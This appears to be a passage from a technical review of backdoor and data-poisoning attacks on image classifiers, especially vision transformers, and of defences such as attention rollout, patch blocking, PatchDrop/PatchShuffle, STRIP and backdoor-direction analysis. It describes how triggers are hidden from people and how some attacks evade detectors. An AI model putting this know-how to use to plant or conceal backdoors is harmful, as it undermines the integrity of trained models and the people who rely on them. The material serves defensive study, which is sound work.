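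Averaging affected PSNR even more. The white square averaged 97 and the faint trigger 43, because the many windows that the square doesn't touch have very high scores. In the worst window, the white square scored 36.3, lower than the faint trigger's 41.6 but still higher than the 34.3 for WaNet's warping. The square's lead over WaNet is hard to explain, since the square would fill more than half of a window that contains all of it.

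The lowest SSIM in any window is therefore a better warning sign than the average, at least for patches, but it still doesn't measure what people see. Li and colleagues used these scores to support their claim about human observers and did not test the triggers on people. Calculating a score also requires the original picture, which an auditor inspecting a training set usually doesn't have. Wang and colleagues had already criticised SSIM and simple pixel distances for not matching human vision, and they based their trigger on vision research instead.

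### Visible to people but well hidden in the model

The triggers that are hardest for people to see may not be the ones that leave the fewest traces in a model. Liu and colleagues compared the traces left by six attacks using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. At several points during training, they estimated the mutual information between the network's last hidden layer and the input picture, and between that layer and the network's own prediction. They then calculated how far the attacker's target class differed from the average of the other classes. A low "stealth score" on this measure means that the poisoned class develops much like a clean one.

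With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, the visible patch of *BadNets* scored lowest, at 0.28. WaNet's warping scored 0.40. FTrojan, whose trigger was so faint that its SSIM was close to 1, scored highest, at 0.55. Liu and colleagues suggest that a network learns a patch quickly and keeps the information about the rest of the picture, so it still represents poisoned images much like ordinary ones. In their account, a pattern blended over the whole picture damages the other features, and the network keeps little except the trigger.

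Across the six attacks, they found no positive correlation between looking normal and being well hidden in the model. But the order changed in two other settings, one with fewer poisoned images and one with a different dataset, where the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues scored slightly lower than the patch. This comparison is uncertain because the label-consistent attack poisons a different share of the data.

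An auditor couldn't use this score to find poisoned images, because calculating it requires knowing which images are poisoned. The finding is still useful for planning an audit. Machine methods may still work on a training set in which people find nothing suspicious, and a model that seems normal may have learned from pictures with an obvious patch.

### What carries over to vision transformers

WaNet and BppAttack are dirty-label attacks, and both papers tested them on convolutional networks. In a training set, most of their altered pictures would carry a wrong label, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit". The viewers only judged whether each picture was genuine, so the tests don't measure how many poisoned images an auditor would find by checking the labels as well. A clean-label attack has no wrong labels to find, but the attacker may have to alter the pictures further to make the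 model learn the trigger, as Turner and colleagues did. The tests of warping and colour reduction don't show whether people would notice those further alterations.

A warped stop sign looks the same to people whether someone uses it to train a convolutional network or a vision transformer, so a *d′* measured for a given set of pictures applies to both. But one model may learn a trigger that is too faint for the other to learn, so an attacker may need different pictures for each model, and the measured *d′* may not apply to them.

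Nguyen and Tran varied the trigger strength in a single network. When the warping was very weak, the network treated the poisoned images like ordinary pictures with wrong labels, and the attack succeeded less often. Wang and colleagues also found a lower success rate when they made their colour change as small as possible. Li and colleagues compared several convolutional video models. The attack succeeded about 80% of the time on two of them. Another learned the backdoor only when the trigger changed more than ten times as many components of the video as those two had needed.

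Li and colleagues also trained TimeSformer, a video transformer, on poisoned data, and it assigned 97.8% of triggered videos to the attacker's class. Transformers can therefore learn a faint trigger, but Li and colleagues did not look for the faintest one it could learn. People should find poisoned images more easily than the 2021 viewers did if a vision transformer needs stronger warping than the networks in the WaNet paper, and less easily if weaker warping is enough. Only tests with images made for transformers can settle this, and researchers began publishing them in 2024.

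## 2022 to 2024: what a transformer's attention shows about a trigger

A reviewer who can't see a trigger might still find it by checking which parts of a picture a trained model used. For a vision transformer, an attention map marks the patches the model used for a prediction. In 2022, Subramanya and colleagues reported that these maps mark the trigger in backdoored transformers but not in convolutional networks. However, they made their maps from images containing the trigger, and a map of a poisoned training image can look quite different.

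### Why the attention weights are not enough

The simplest attention map shows how much weight the class token gives to each patch token in the last layer. This map can be misleading because every layer mixes information from other tokens into each token. By the last layer, a token that started as a patch of bicycle wheel may also carry information about a trigger elsewhere in the picture.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) measured this problem in a six-layer language model that predicted whether the next verb in a sentence would be singular or plural. They blanked out one word at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They then ranked the words by this measure of importance and by attention weight, and compared the two rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones,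 was 0.69 in the first layer, slightly below zero in the third and fourth, and 0.29 in the last.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema's solution, attention rollout, estimates how much information each token has received from each original patch. In a ViT it works as follows:

1. Average the attention weights of all heads in a layer. This gives one table *W*, in which each row shows where one token gets its information.
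2. Calculate *A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*, where *I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This accounts for the fact that each layer adds the result of self-attention to the token's previous vector, so the token keeps its own information too.
3. Multiply the tables of all layers, with the last layer on the left: *R* = *A*ₗ … *A*₂*A*₁, where *l* is the number of layers.
4. Take the class token's row of *R*, remove the entry for the class token itself, and arrange the other 196 entries in a 14 by 14 grid.

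As a simple example, suppose a model has two layers, one head and three tokens: the class token, a patch showing a mountain bike and a patch showing the trigger. In the first layer, the bike token gives a weight of 0.8 to the trigger token and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens take information only from themselves. In the second layer, the class token gives 0.6 to the bike token, 0.2 to the trigger token and 0.2 to itself. Based on the last layer alone, the bike seems three times as important as the trigger.

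Step 2 changes the bike token's row in the first layer to 0.4 for the trigger and 0.6 for the bike. The class token's row in the second layer becomes 0.3 for the bike token, 0.1 for the trigger token and 0.6 for itself. Information from the trigger patch can reach the class token directly, with weight 0.1, or through the bike token, with weight 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, for a total of 0.22. The bike patch gets 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, so the trigger now ranks higher.

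In the verb experiment, rollout raised the correlation with word importance in the last layer from 0.29 to 0.71. It helped much less in a model that classified text as positive or negative, where rollout's correlation with a different measure of importance was only 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout makes many simplifying assumptions. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, criticised it for using only the attention weights. Rollout ignores the values those weights multiply and the small networks that process each token separately, and it can't distinguish a patch that supports a prediction from one that counts against it.

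### Explaining one prediction with gradients

Rollout also gives the same map for every class. If a model calls a triggered picture of a bike an iPod, the map can't show whether a marked patch made the model favour "iPod" or "mountain bike". Subramanya and colleagues therefore used a gradient-weighted form, GradRollout. The gradient of a class score with respect to an attention weight is the rate at which the score changes as that weight increases. *BEE* (2024), which presents another explanation method, gives this formula for layer *b*:

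$$A'_b = I + \mathbb{E}_h(A_b \circ G_b)$$

*A*_b holds the attention weights of each head, and *G*_b holds their gradients. The circle multiplies the two entry by entry, and 𝔼ₕ averages over heads. The remaining steps are the same as in rollout.

To apply this to the three-token example, suppose each patch starts with one unit of information and the model only applies attention and adds each token's previous vector to the result. After the first layer, the trigger token holds 2 units of trigger information, and the bike token holds 1.2 units of bike and 0.8 of trigger. The class token then receives 0.2 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88 units of trigger and 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72 units of bike. If these amounts are the scores for "iPod" and "mountain bike", the model predicts "iPod".

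Raising the class token's weight on the trigger token would add trigger information at a rate of 2, so the gradient for "iPod" is 2. Multiplying it by the weight gives 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. For the bike token, the gradient is 0.8 and the product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Doing the same for the first layer and multiplying the tables gives the last two rows below. Values can be compared only within a row, because the methods use different scales.

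| Map | Trigger patch | Bike patch |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in the last layer | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Attention rollout | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout for "iPod" | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout for "mountain bike" | 0 | 0.81 |

All four rows come from the same picture and the same attention weights. The gradient-weighted maps differ because each explains the score of one class, so they are more useful for investigating a wrong prediction. According to *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026), gradients also account for the non-linear steps and the final classifier, which rollout leaves out.

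The result is still an approximation. In the example, bike information adds nothing to the "iPod" score, but the bike patch gets 0.48 because its token also carries trigger information.

### How well different models learned the backdoor

Subramanya and colleagues ran their ImageNet experiment with 600 poisoned images on seven image models, including ViT-Base. They retrained only the last layer of each model. The table gives the success rates of three attacks, averaged over ten pairs of classes.

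| Model | How it combines parts of a picture | Visible patch, wrong labels | Hidden trigger, correct labels | Warping, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Convolution | 63.0% | 55.0% | 12.8% |
| ResNet18 | Convolution | 56.2% | 41.8% | 26.0% |
| ResNet50 | Convolution | 52.4% | 34.8% | 32.2% |
| ViT-Base | Self-attention | 69.6% | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| CaiT | Self-attention | 68.7% | 81.6% | 29.3% |
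| PatchConv | Convolution, then attention | 46.2% | 38.4% | 35.4% |
| ResMLP | Fixed learned weights | 27.0% | 23.2% | 27.8% |

The hidden-trigger attack worked much better on ViT-Base than on ResNet50. Its success rate was higher on ViT-Base in nine of the ten pairs and equal in the other, so the gap doesn't depend on a few unusual classes. The rates varied widely, from 32% to 84% for ViT-Base and from 6% to 60% for ResNet50, so an average is a poor prediction for any particular pair.

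Subramanya and colleagues call ViT the least robust of the architectures, but CaiT, a deeper relative of ViT, had a slightly higher average over the three attacks (59.9% compared with 57.6%). PatchConv, which uses attention only to combine the results of its convolutional layers, was about as vulnerable as ResNet50. Three of the averages probably leave out some pairs. With 50 validation pictures for each of ten source classes, every average should be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, but the unrounded figures of 68.67% and 29.30% for CaiT and 32.22% for ResNet50 are not.

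These models differ in many ways besides attention, so Subramanya and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison. They trained two versions of a smaller transformer, ViT-Small, one with standard self-attention and one with ResMLP's layers in its place. ResMLP's layers mix the patches with weights that stay fixed after training. Self-attention calculates new weights for each picture, so a single patch can get most of the weight.

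Replacing self-attention lowered the average success rate of the three attacks from 50.9% to 37.4%. The hidden-trigger attack fell from 56.2% to 37.4%, the visible patch from 69.0% to 54.4% and the warping from 27.4% to 20.4%. This supports the idea that self-attention makes backdoors easier to plant, but the new version was also less accurate on clean pictures (72.7% instead of 78.2%), and weaker features might account for part of the fall in attack success. The attacks still succeeded more than a third of the time on average without self-attention, so removing it doesn't replace checking the data.

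In 2023, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues argued in *You Are Catching My Attention* that vision transformers are especially sensitive to triggers that fill exactly one patch, and less sensitive than convolutional networks to faint patterns blended over the whole picture. But attacks with patch-sized triggers succeeded only about 2 to 5 percentage points more often on transformers than on convolutional networks. The trigger also doesn't have to fit a patch exactly, since those in the ImageNet experiment were 30 pixels wide and couldn't line up with a grid of 16-pixel patches.

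### Where the maps point on triggered images

For the test with maps, Subramanya and colleagues chose the hidden-trigger attack because the models had never seen the trigger during training. They gave each backdoored model triggered images and mapped the class it predicted, using GradRollout for the transformers and Grad-CAM for the convolutional networks. Grad-CAM combines the activations of a late convolutional layer with the gradients of a class score to produce a coarse map.

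They then placed a square the size of the trigger on the most strongly marked area and measured its intersection over union with the trigger, which is the area the two squares share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1 and no overlap scores 0. In the 2022 version of the study, the average score was 0.66 for CaiT, 0.47 for ViT-Base and 0.27 for PatchConv. The convolutional networks scored lower, with 0.19 for VGG16, 0.07 for ResNet18 and 0.04 for ResNet50. Placing the square at random would give about 0.01.

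For two squares of equal size, a score of 0.47 means that one covers about 64% of the other. The map for ViT-Base would therefore usually direct a person to the right part of the picture, but not to the exact outline of the trigger.

The low scores for convolutional networks make their maps look worse than they are if the averages include pictures on which the attack failed. It failed on about two thirds of the triggered pictures given to ResNet50, and a map that explains a correct prediction of "mountain bike" should mark the bike. But the most strongly marked area also missed the trigger in the pictures the researchers examined where the attack had succeeded.

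Two alternatives to Grad-CAM did no better on ResNet18, so Subramanya and colleagues concluded that the cause was the architecture, not the choice of map. That may be true for hidden triggers, but not for convolutional networks in general. Their paper cites earlier work in which such maps found triggers that were visible in the training images.

### Blocking the marked area

If a map marks the trigger, covering the marked area should restore the correct prediction. Subramanya and colleagues covered that area with a black square and ran the model on the picture again. The table shows the results for the hidden-trigger attack. Accuracy on pictures without a trigger also changes because the defence covers part of every picture.

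| Model | Attack success before blocking | Attack success after blocking | Clean accuracy before blocking | Clean accuracy after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 55.0% | 49.0% | 71.6% | 59.0% |
| ResNet18 | 41.8% | 42.6% | 66.7% | 55.4% |
| ResNet50 | 34.8% | 37.2% | 73.9% | 63.5% |
| ViT-Base | 61.4% | 16.4% | 79.0% | 76.9% |
| PatchConv | 38.4% | 14.4% | 80.3% | 76.0% |
| CaiT | 81.6% | 31.0% | 81.7% | 74.2% |

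This is stronger evidence than the overlap scores because it tests whether the marked area affected the prediction. For ViT-Base, the attack success rate fell in all ten pairs of classes. The model classified 21.4% of the triggered pictures correctly before blocking and 66% afterwards. It still put 16.4% in the attacker's class, and the remaining pictures, about 18%, in other wrong classes.

For ResNet50, blocking could even help the attacker. For the mountain bike and iPod pair, the attack success rate rose from 42% to 62%, while accuracy on clean bike pictures fell from 74% to 38%. The black square probably covered part of the bike and left the trigger visible.

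The defence needs an estimate of the trigger's size. Subramanya and colleagues tried squares from 10 to 70 pixels wide, and a square the same size as the trigger worked best. Nearly all sizes were better than no defence according to the 2022 version of the paper, and all of them were according to the later version. The defence also has to run each picture through the model twice.

To reduce the loss of accuracy, the researchers also covered the most strongly marked area of pictures during training, so that the model learned to use more of each picture. This lowered the attack's success rate on ViT-Base after blocking from 16.4% to 12.6%. With the defence in use, accuracy on clean pictures of the source classes rose from 73.2% to 76.4%. Leaving out the area's tokens instead of blackening it lowered the success rate to 8.0%, but some of those averages again cannot come from ten pairs of 50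 pictures, so the comparison is less certain.

They also tried STRIP, an older check that blends each incoming picture with 100 clean ones. A trigger should keep the prediction stable despite the blending, but on ImageNet the difference between clean and triggered pictures was too small to reliably reveal a trigger, particularly for ResNet and ResMLP. Later defences for transformers drop or shuffle patches instead of using a map.

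Blocking did little against WaNet's warping, which has no single location. Covering the area picked out by the map cut the attack's success rate on ViT-Base from 41.8% to 36.0%, while covering a random area cut it to 39.6%. If the test used 500 pictures, as the other tests on ViT-Base apparently did, the difference between the two is 18 pictures. A slight warp would therefore be hard to find with a map, even on a triggered image.

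### Poisoning did not change the attention

The researchers retrained only the last layer of ViT-Base, so the poisoned images could not have taught the model to attend to the trigger. Because the matrices that produce queries, keys and values did not change, the clean and backdoored models give exactly the same attention weights, and the same rollout map, for any picture.

The gradient-weighted map can change, but only in one way. Let *h* be the class token's vector after the last transformer layer, and *w*ₖ the last layer's weights for class *k*. The score for that class, apart from a constant, and its gradient with respect to an attention weight *a* are:

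$$s_k = w_k \cdot h \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial s_k}{\partial a} = w_k \cdot \frac{\partial h}{\partial a}$$

Neither *h* nor its gradient depends on the last layer, so both are the same in the two models. Poisoning changed only *w*ₖ. The transformer already passed information about the trigger patch to the class token, and retraining the last layer made that information raise the score for "iPod".

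This fits Subramanya and colleagues' suggestion that ViTs are vulnerable because self-attention preserves simple visual details deep into the network. It also fits a general point in *Class-Discriminative Attention Maps for Vision Transformers*, which describes ordinary attention maps as unaffected by what a later classifier does with the features.

A raw attention map therefore can't reveal this kind of backdoor, even on a triggered image. It may highlight the patch, but it would highlight the same patch in a clean model, where the patch does no harm. A gradient-weighted map is more informative, and comparing it with the clean model's map for the same class would show how much of the highlighting comes from the poisoning. A developer who downloads a pretrained transformer and replaces its final layer could make this comparison by training another final layer on data they trust.

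The experiment also can't show what happens when a developer trains every layer. That training can change the queries and keys, so poisoned images might strengthen the attention to a trigger. Some later attacks are designed to keep the attention looking normal.

### Maps of images in the training set

An auditor looks at training images, but the poisoned images in a hidden-trigger attack don't contain the trigger, so a map can't mark it. After training, the model should predict "iPod" for a poisoned picture of an iPod, and a map that marks the iPod would look normal. All the successful maps for ViT-Base came from images that contained the trigger.

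Maps of training images can help if the attacker pasted the trigger into those images. *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models that learn from unlabelled images. The dataset had about 127,000 images from 100 ImageNet classes. In one test, about 650 of these images, half of the attacker's target class, had a visible patch covering about 5% of the image.

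The PatchSearch method first trains a model on the poisoned data and groups pictures with similar features. It uses Grad-CAM to find the area that best explains why a picture belongs to its group, cuts out that area and pastes it onto other pictures. If many of those pictures move to the first picture's group, the area is behaving like a trigger. The method then trains a separate classifier to find more pictures containing the most suspicious patches.

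With a ViT-Base model, PatchSearch found 98.8% of the poisoned images, but slightly more than half of the images it removed were clean. It removed only about 1,570 images on average, so it lost less than 1% of the clean data. It also found 98.0% of the poisoned images with a ResNet18, which confirms that Grad-CAM can locate a visible trigger in a convolutional network.

PatchSearch uses its map only to decide where to look. Its evidence comes from pasting the marked patch onto unrelated pictures and checking whether the predictions change. A person could do the same by hand with a sticker that a map marks. With a hidden-trigger poison there is no patch to cut out, so neither the map nor the pasting test would help.

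### When people read the maps

Reviewers who don't know what to look for may struggle to recognise even a visible signal in a map. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied models that had learned to rely on an irrelevant feature, such as a text tag on an X-ray. Such reliance resembles a backdoor, although the researchers tested only convolutional networks and used other kinds of map.

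Researchers asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some saw maps of the pixels that influenced a prediction, some saw other explanations, and a control group saw only the predictions. The researchers told some participants, but not others, about possible irrelevant signals.

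Uninformed participants gave faulty models a median rating of 3 with maps and 4 without any explanation. The maps made them somewhat more doubtful, but no type of explanation led them to clearly reject the faulty models. The median with maps was also 3 among participants who knew about the possible signals. Only informed participants who used a method that tests a model for a named concept rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2.

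The maps could also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues used the similarity index SSIM to compare each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. For the dog pictures, maps based on plain gradients scored 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it didn't. A reviewer who saw the tag marked could not have concluded from the map alone that the model used it. The same could happen with a logo or a bright sticker in an honest training set.

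To confirm that a model relies on a visible signal, they advise using pictures that contain the signal and making the map for the class associated with it. Subramanya and colleagues met both conditions because they had added the trigger to the pictures and the successful attacks revealed the class. An auditor with a set of hidden-trigger poisons has no picture that contains the trigger and usually doesn't know which class the attacker chose. Normal-looking maps of the training images are therefore very weak evidence that the set is clean.

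## 2022 to 2026: detecting triggered images and backdoored transformers

Hidden-trigger poisons keep the trigger out of the training set, but the attacker must still include it in an image given to the trained model. A defender can therefore look for the trigger after training, by testing each incoming image or examining the model. The attention-guided blocking of Subramanya and colleagues works on incoming images but does little against a trigger that covers the whole image. Doan, Lao and colleagues (2022) proposed a test in *Defending Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformer via Patch Processing* that needs no attention map and targets both small triggers and those spread across the image.

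### Dropping and shuffling patches

The method makes many altered copies of an image and counts how often the model's prediction changes. One test, PatchDrop, removes randomly chosen patches, and the other, PatchShuffle, moves all the patches to random places. Both changes happen before the model adds its position vectors, so a moved patch gets the vector of its new place.

Doan and colleagues first measured how these changes affect poisoned models. On CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs, a ViT lost little accuracy on clean pictures even when almost half of each picture was missing. Removing only a few patches sharply reduced the success rate of an attack that used a small square as its trigger. In convolutional networks, clean accuracy fell faster and the attack's success rate fell more slowly.

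A simplified calculation shows why dropping patches can expose a small trigger. Suppose the square lies inside one cell of an 8 by 8 grid, and each copy loses 6 of the 64 cells. Each copy then has a 9.4% chance of losing the square, and the chance that at least one of 20 copies loses it is 1 − (58/64)²⁰, or about 86%. Without the square, the model has to use the rest of the picture, so its prediction changes. Its prediction for a clean stop sign may never change, because each copy still has 58 cells.

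Shuffling patches works better than dropping them when the trigger is a reflection that covers the whole picture, because the patches left after dropping still show the reflection. Shuffling breaks up the object, so predictions for clean pictures often change. In a triggered picture, every patch keeps its piece of the reflection, so the model tends to still predict the attacker's class.

The two tests therefore look for opposite signs. For an image *x*, let *F*_d(*x*) be the number of PatchDrop copies whose prediction differs from the original one, and *F*_s(*x*) the same number for PatchShuffle. The defender calculates both for a set of fewer than 1,000 clean images, then sets a threshold *k*_d at the 90th percentile of *F*_d and a threshold *k*_s at the 10th percentile of *F*_s. The method marks *x* as triggered if:

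$$F_d(x) > k_d \quad \text{or} \quad F_s(x) < k_s$$

The table shows the results for a ViT. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with pictures of 64 by 64 pixels.

| Dataset | Square: detected | Square: false alarms | Reflection: detected | Reflection: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1% | 0.5% | 90.0% | 16.8% |
| Traffic signs | 94.9% | 1.2% | 84.1% | 4.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 95.8% | 35.3% | 90.9% | 12.3% |

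Doan and colleagues write that the method wrongly marks less than 3% of clean images when the trigger is a square, but their figure for TinyImageNet is 35.3%. That figure is also hard to reconcile with the decision rule. At most 10% of the clean images used to set the thresholds can lie above the 90th percentile and at most 10% below the 10th, so the two tests together should wrongly mark no more than about 20% of similar images. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

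False alarms matter a lot when triggered images are rare. If 100 of 100,000 incoming images carried the square, the method would catch about 90 of them at the CIFAR-10 rates and raise about 520 false alarms, which a person could check. At the TinyImageNet rates, it would catch 96 and raise about 35,000 false alarms.

The method worked better on transformers than on convolutional networks. For reflections on TinyImageNet, it detected 90.9% of triggered images with the ViT but only 12.0% with a ResNet18. For the square on CIFAR-10, the detection rates were similar, but the method falsely flagged 10.7% of clean images with the ResNet18.

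Doan and colleagues also used the method to clean a training set that contained the square. They trained a model and flagged every training image whose prediction changed even once when patches were missing, or stayed the same even once after shuffling. After they deleted the flagged images and trained again, attack success fell to about chance, and the ViT's clean accuracy fell by at most about one percentage point.

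This can only work if the training images contain the trigger, as they did in these dirty-label attacks. After a hidden-trigger attack, PatchDrop might still catch the triggered images that the attacker later shows the model, since blocking the trigger worked on them. But Doan and colleagues did not test PatchDrop on clean-label attacks.

### Detectors built for convolutional networks

Most older detectors were developed for convolutional networks. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues, 2026) describes existing defences as much less effective on ViTs. The reasons differ by detector, and some of the weaknesses have little to do with transformers.

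STRIP, the blending check from the previous section, measures the entropy of the model's predictions for the blended pictures:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

*p*ₖ is the model's probability for class *k*. A blended picture with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three classes has an entropy of about 1.49, while one with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 for two classes has an entropy of about 0.14. STRIP treats low entropy as a sign of a trigger.

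STRIP's poor results on ImageNet were even worse for a ResNet than for the ViT, so self-attention can't be the main cause. A more general explanation, from *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021), is that blending can also obscure the trigger. In that paper's tests, STRIP detected 96.3% of triggered images on CIFAR-10, 74.0% on traffic signs and 63.4% on small pictures of clothing, though the paper was proposing a competing method. *Not All Prompts Are Secure* (2024) reports that STRIP missed about half of the triggered images for three older attacks on ViTs.

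Beatrix, which *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) introduced, looks for unusual combinations of features. It takes the feature vector *v* that an image produces in one layer and calculates the Gram matrix:

$$G = vv^{T}$$

The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the product of features *i* and *j*. Suppose two features each range from 0 to 3 in clean pictures of birds but are never high together. An image with a value of 3 for both would look normal if Beatrix checked each feature separately, but the product of 9 would stand out because clean pictures have products close to 0. Beatrix compares these products with those of clean images from the class the model predicted, and flags outliers. It also uses higher-order versions, which raise each feature to a power before multiplying.

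In a convolutional network, each of these features comes from a filter applied across the whole picture. The nearest equivalent in a ViT is one of the 768 entries in a token. Karayalçin and colleagues point out that a transformer's learned features do not necessarily correspond to single entries. A feature may be spread over many entries, and raising each entry to a power separately would then mix that feature with others. This gives reason to doubt that Beatrix works as well on ViTs, though it is an inference rather than a measured result. *Megatron* (2024) presents a clean-label attack on ViTs and reports that it evades both Beatrix and patch processing.

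Karayalçin and colleagues measured how well a third idea carries over to ViTs. In earlier work on convolutional networks, small pixel changes designed to cause any error tended to push clean pictures into the attacker's class, which would reveal that class to a defender. On ViTs trained with the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, the effect was clearest for BppAttack's colour-reduction trigger. With the BadNets patch and WaNet's warping, at most about 5% of pictures moved into the attacker's class, and other classes attracted similar shares. Results on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, were closer to those for convolutional networks.

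### The direction of a backdoor

Karayalçin and colleagues also asked how a ViT represents a trigger internally. They used publicly available ViT-Base models that other researchers had poisoned with dirty-label attacks, at poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. For each model, they took pairs of pictures that were identical except for the trigger and averaged the difference in the model's activations:

$$r^{l} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\tilde{x}_i^{\,l} - x_i^{\,l}\right)$$

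Here *N* is the number of pairs, *x*ᵢˡ holds the activations of clean picture *i* at layer *l*, and *x̃*ᵢˡ holds those of the same picture with the trigger. The result *r*ˡ is the backdoor direction at that layer.

For example, suppose each picture's activations are just two numbers. The trigger changes one picture's activations from (1, 4) to (6, 5) and another's from (3, 2) to (8, 1). The differences are (5, 1) and (5, −1), and their average is (5, 0). Averaging cancels the part that varies between pictures and leaves the shift they share.

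The researchers tested whether the shared shift causes the backdoor behaviour or is only a side effect. When they added the direction to the activations of clean pictures, the models put 93.7% of them in the attacker's class. When they subtracted it from the activations of triggered pictures, the models classified 53.8% correctly, up from 2.1%. These are averages over 33 models on which the original attack succeeded at least 90% of the time. When they changed only the class token, the models put 67.6% of clean pictures in the attacker's class and classified 21.3% of triggered pictures correctly.

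They also changed the weights so that the model could no longer produce the direction:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^{T}W$$

*W* is a matrix whose output the model adds to its tokens, and *r̂* is the backdoor direction scaled to length 1. The subtraction removes the part of the output that points along *r̂*. In the example, *r̂* is (1, 0), so a layer that used to add (5, 1) to a token would now add (0, 1).

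This lowered the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The success rate fell below 5% for every attack except the one on CIFAR-100 that blends a pattern over the whole picture, where it stayed high. The models then classified 64.7% of triggered pictures correctly. Karayalçin and colleagues attribute at least part of the shortfall from clean accuracy to the trigger distorting the picture. Together, the tests are good evidence that the direction causes the backdoor behaviour in most of these models.

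The type of trigger affected where the direction appeared. Information about faint triggers, such as WaNet's warping, reached the class token in earlier layers than information about fixed patterns did. The researchers suggest that a model can recognise a faint trigger separately in each token, but needs different features to recognise each part of a fixed pattern. This may also help explain why some triggers spread across the image survive shuffling.

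A defender couldn't find the direction this way, because the calculation requires the trigger. Removing the direction from the weights therefore tests how the backdoor works, but it isn't a practical repair.

### Looking for a backdoor in the weights

Karayalçin and colleagues also propose a check that needs neither the trigger nor any images. They assume that training on a faint trigger creates a shortcut from the early layers to the attacker's class. The last layer of a ViT has a row of weights for each class, which gives the direction that raises that class's score. The check multiplies this row by the output matrices of the early layers and adds up the entries whose size exceeds a threshold *t*. A high total means these layers can push the tokens strongly towards the class.

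A backdoored class should have a much higher total than the others. The check subtracts the second-highest total from the highest, then divides the difference by *t* or by the standard deviation of all totals except the highest, whichever is larger. It reports a backdoor if the result is above 3.

The check takes about a minute per model. It easily detected WaNet and BppAttack, gave borderline results for another faint trigger and failed completely on patch triggers. Human viewers in the 2022 test showed almost the opposite pattern, as they spotted patches easily but could not distinguish BppAttack's pictures from clean ones.

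These results don't yet show how the check would perform in practice. The researchers tried many combinations of threshold and number of layers, while a defender would have to choose one in advance. The paper's main text also gives no false-alarm rate for clean models. Karayalçin and colleagues say that an attacker who controls the training could avoid the check fairly easily.

All of their models were trained on mislabelled images, so the results may not apply to clean-label attacks. The check seems particularly unsuitable for the hidden-trigger experiment on ImageNet. The researchers retrained only the ViT's last layer, so its early layers could not contain a new shortcut.

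### People judging models instead of images

If people often can't see that an image is poisoned, they may do better by examining how the trained model behaves. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) tested this in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* with 15 people who knew the basics of machine learning, split into three groups of five that each used a different tool. Participants saw ten example classifiers with the correct answers, then judged whether each of 50 others was clean or poisoned.

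Two of the groups used pictures that a computer had altered until a classifier misclassified them. In an ordinary classifier, such changes often look like noise, so Sun and colleagues also made a smoothed version of each classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, cleans up each copy and takes the most common prediction. The changes have to form larger, more recognisable shapes to mislead this version. When the classifier was poisoned, the changes often included patches in the trigger's colours.

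Participants in these two groups could cut out a suspicious patch or copy its colour, paste it onto other pictures and see whether the predictions changed. The third group saw only saliency maps, which mark the parts of a picture that influenced a prediction.

| What participants worked with | Share of classifiers judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Altered pictures from the smoothed classifier | 89% |
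| Altered pictures from the original classifier | 68% |
| Saliency maps of clean pictures | 52% |

The patches that participants made with the smoothed classifiers changed 97% of predictions in poisoned models but only 6% in clean ones, which was a much clearer sign of poisoning than an odd-looking picture. Randomly cut patches changed only 8% of predictions in poisoned models, so the participants' choice of patch mattered.

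Each group had five people, so the exact percentages are uncertain. If individual scores within a group had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the group's average would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. The 37-point gap between the best tool and the saliency maps would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The groups with altered pictures could test their suspicions on the model, while the group with saliency maps could not. The saliency maps also came from clean pictures, which contain no trigger to mark. Because no group inspected training images, the study doesn't directly show that people detect poisoning better by examining a model than by examining its training data. It does show that people with a suitable tool can recognise many poisoned models without seeing the training data.

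This could be especially useful against hidden-trigger poisons. Sun and colleagues used the tool themselves on a two-class network with a hidden-trigger backdoor. Their patches changed the prediction for 99.8% of test pictures, compared with 94.0% for the attacker's own trigger.

But the tool is designed for patches, and Sun and colleagues say it can't be directly applied to warping or reflections. The 50 classifiers came from the simplest round of a public detection challenge, and the paper describes no tests on transformers.

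### Can an attack be both hard to detect and hard to remove?

A defender who suspects a backdoor can also try to remove it without knowing the trigger. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) argue in *Pick your Poison* that this makes poisoning harder for the attacker than most papers suggest. Adding more poisoned images helps a backdoor survive removal but also makes it easier to detect.

Their repair method needs a small set of trusted, correctly labelled images. It starts with a copy of the suspect model and trains the copy to minimise:

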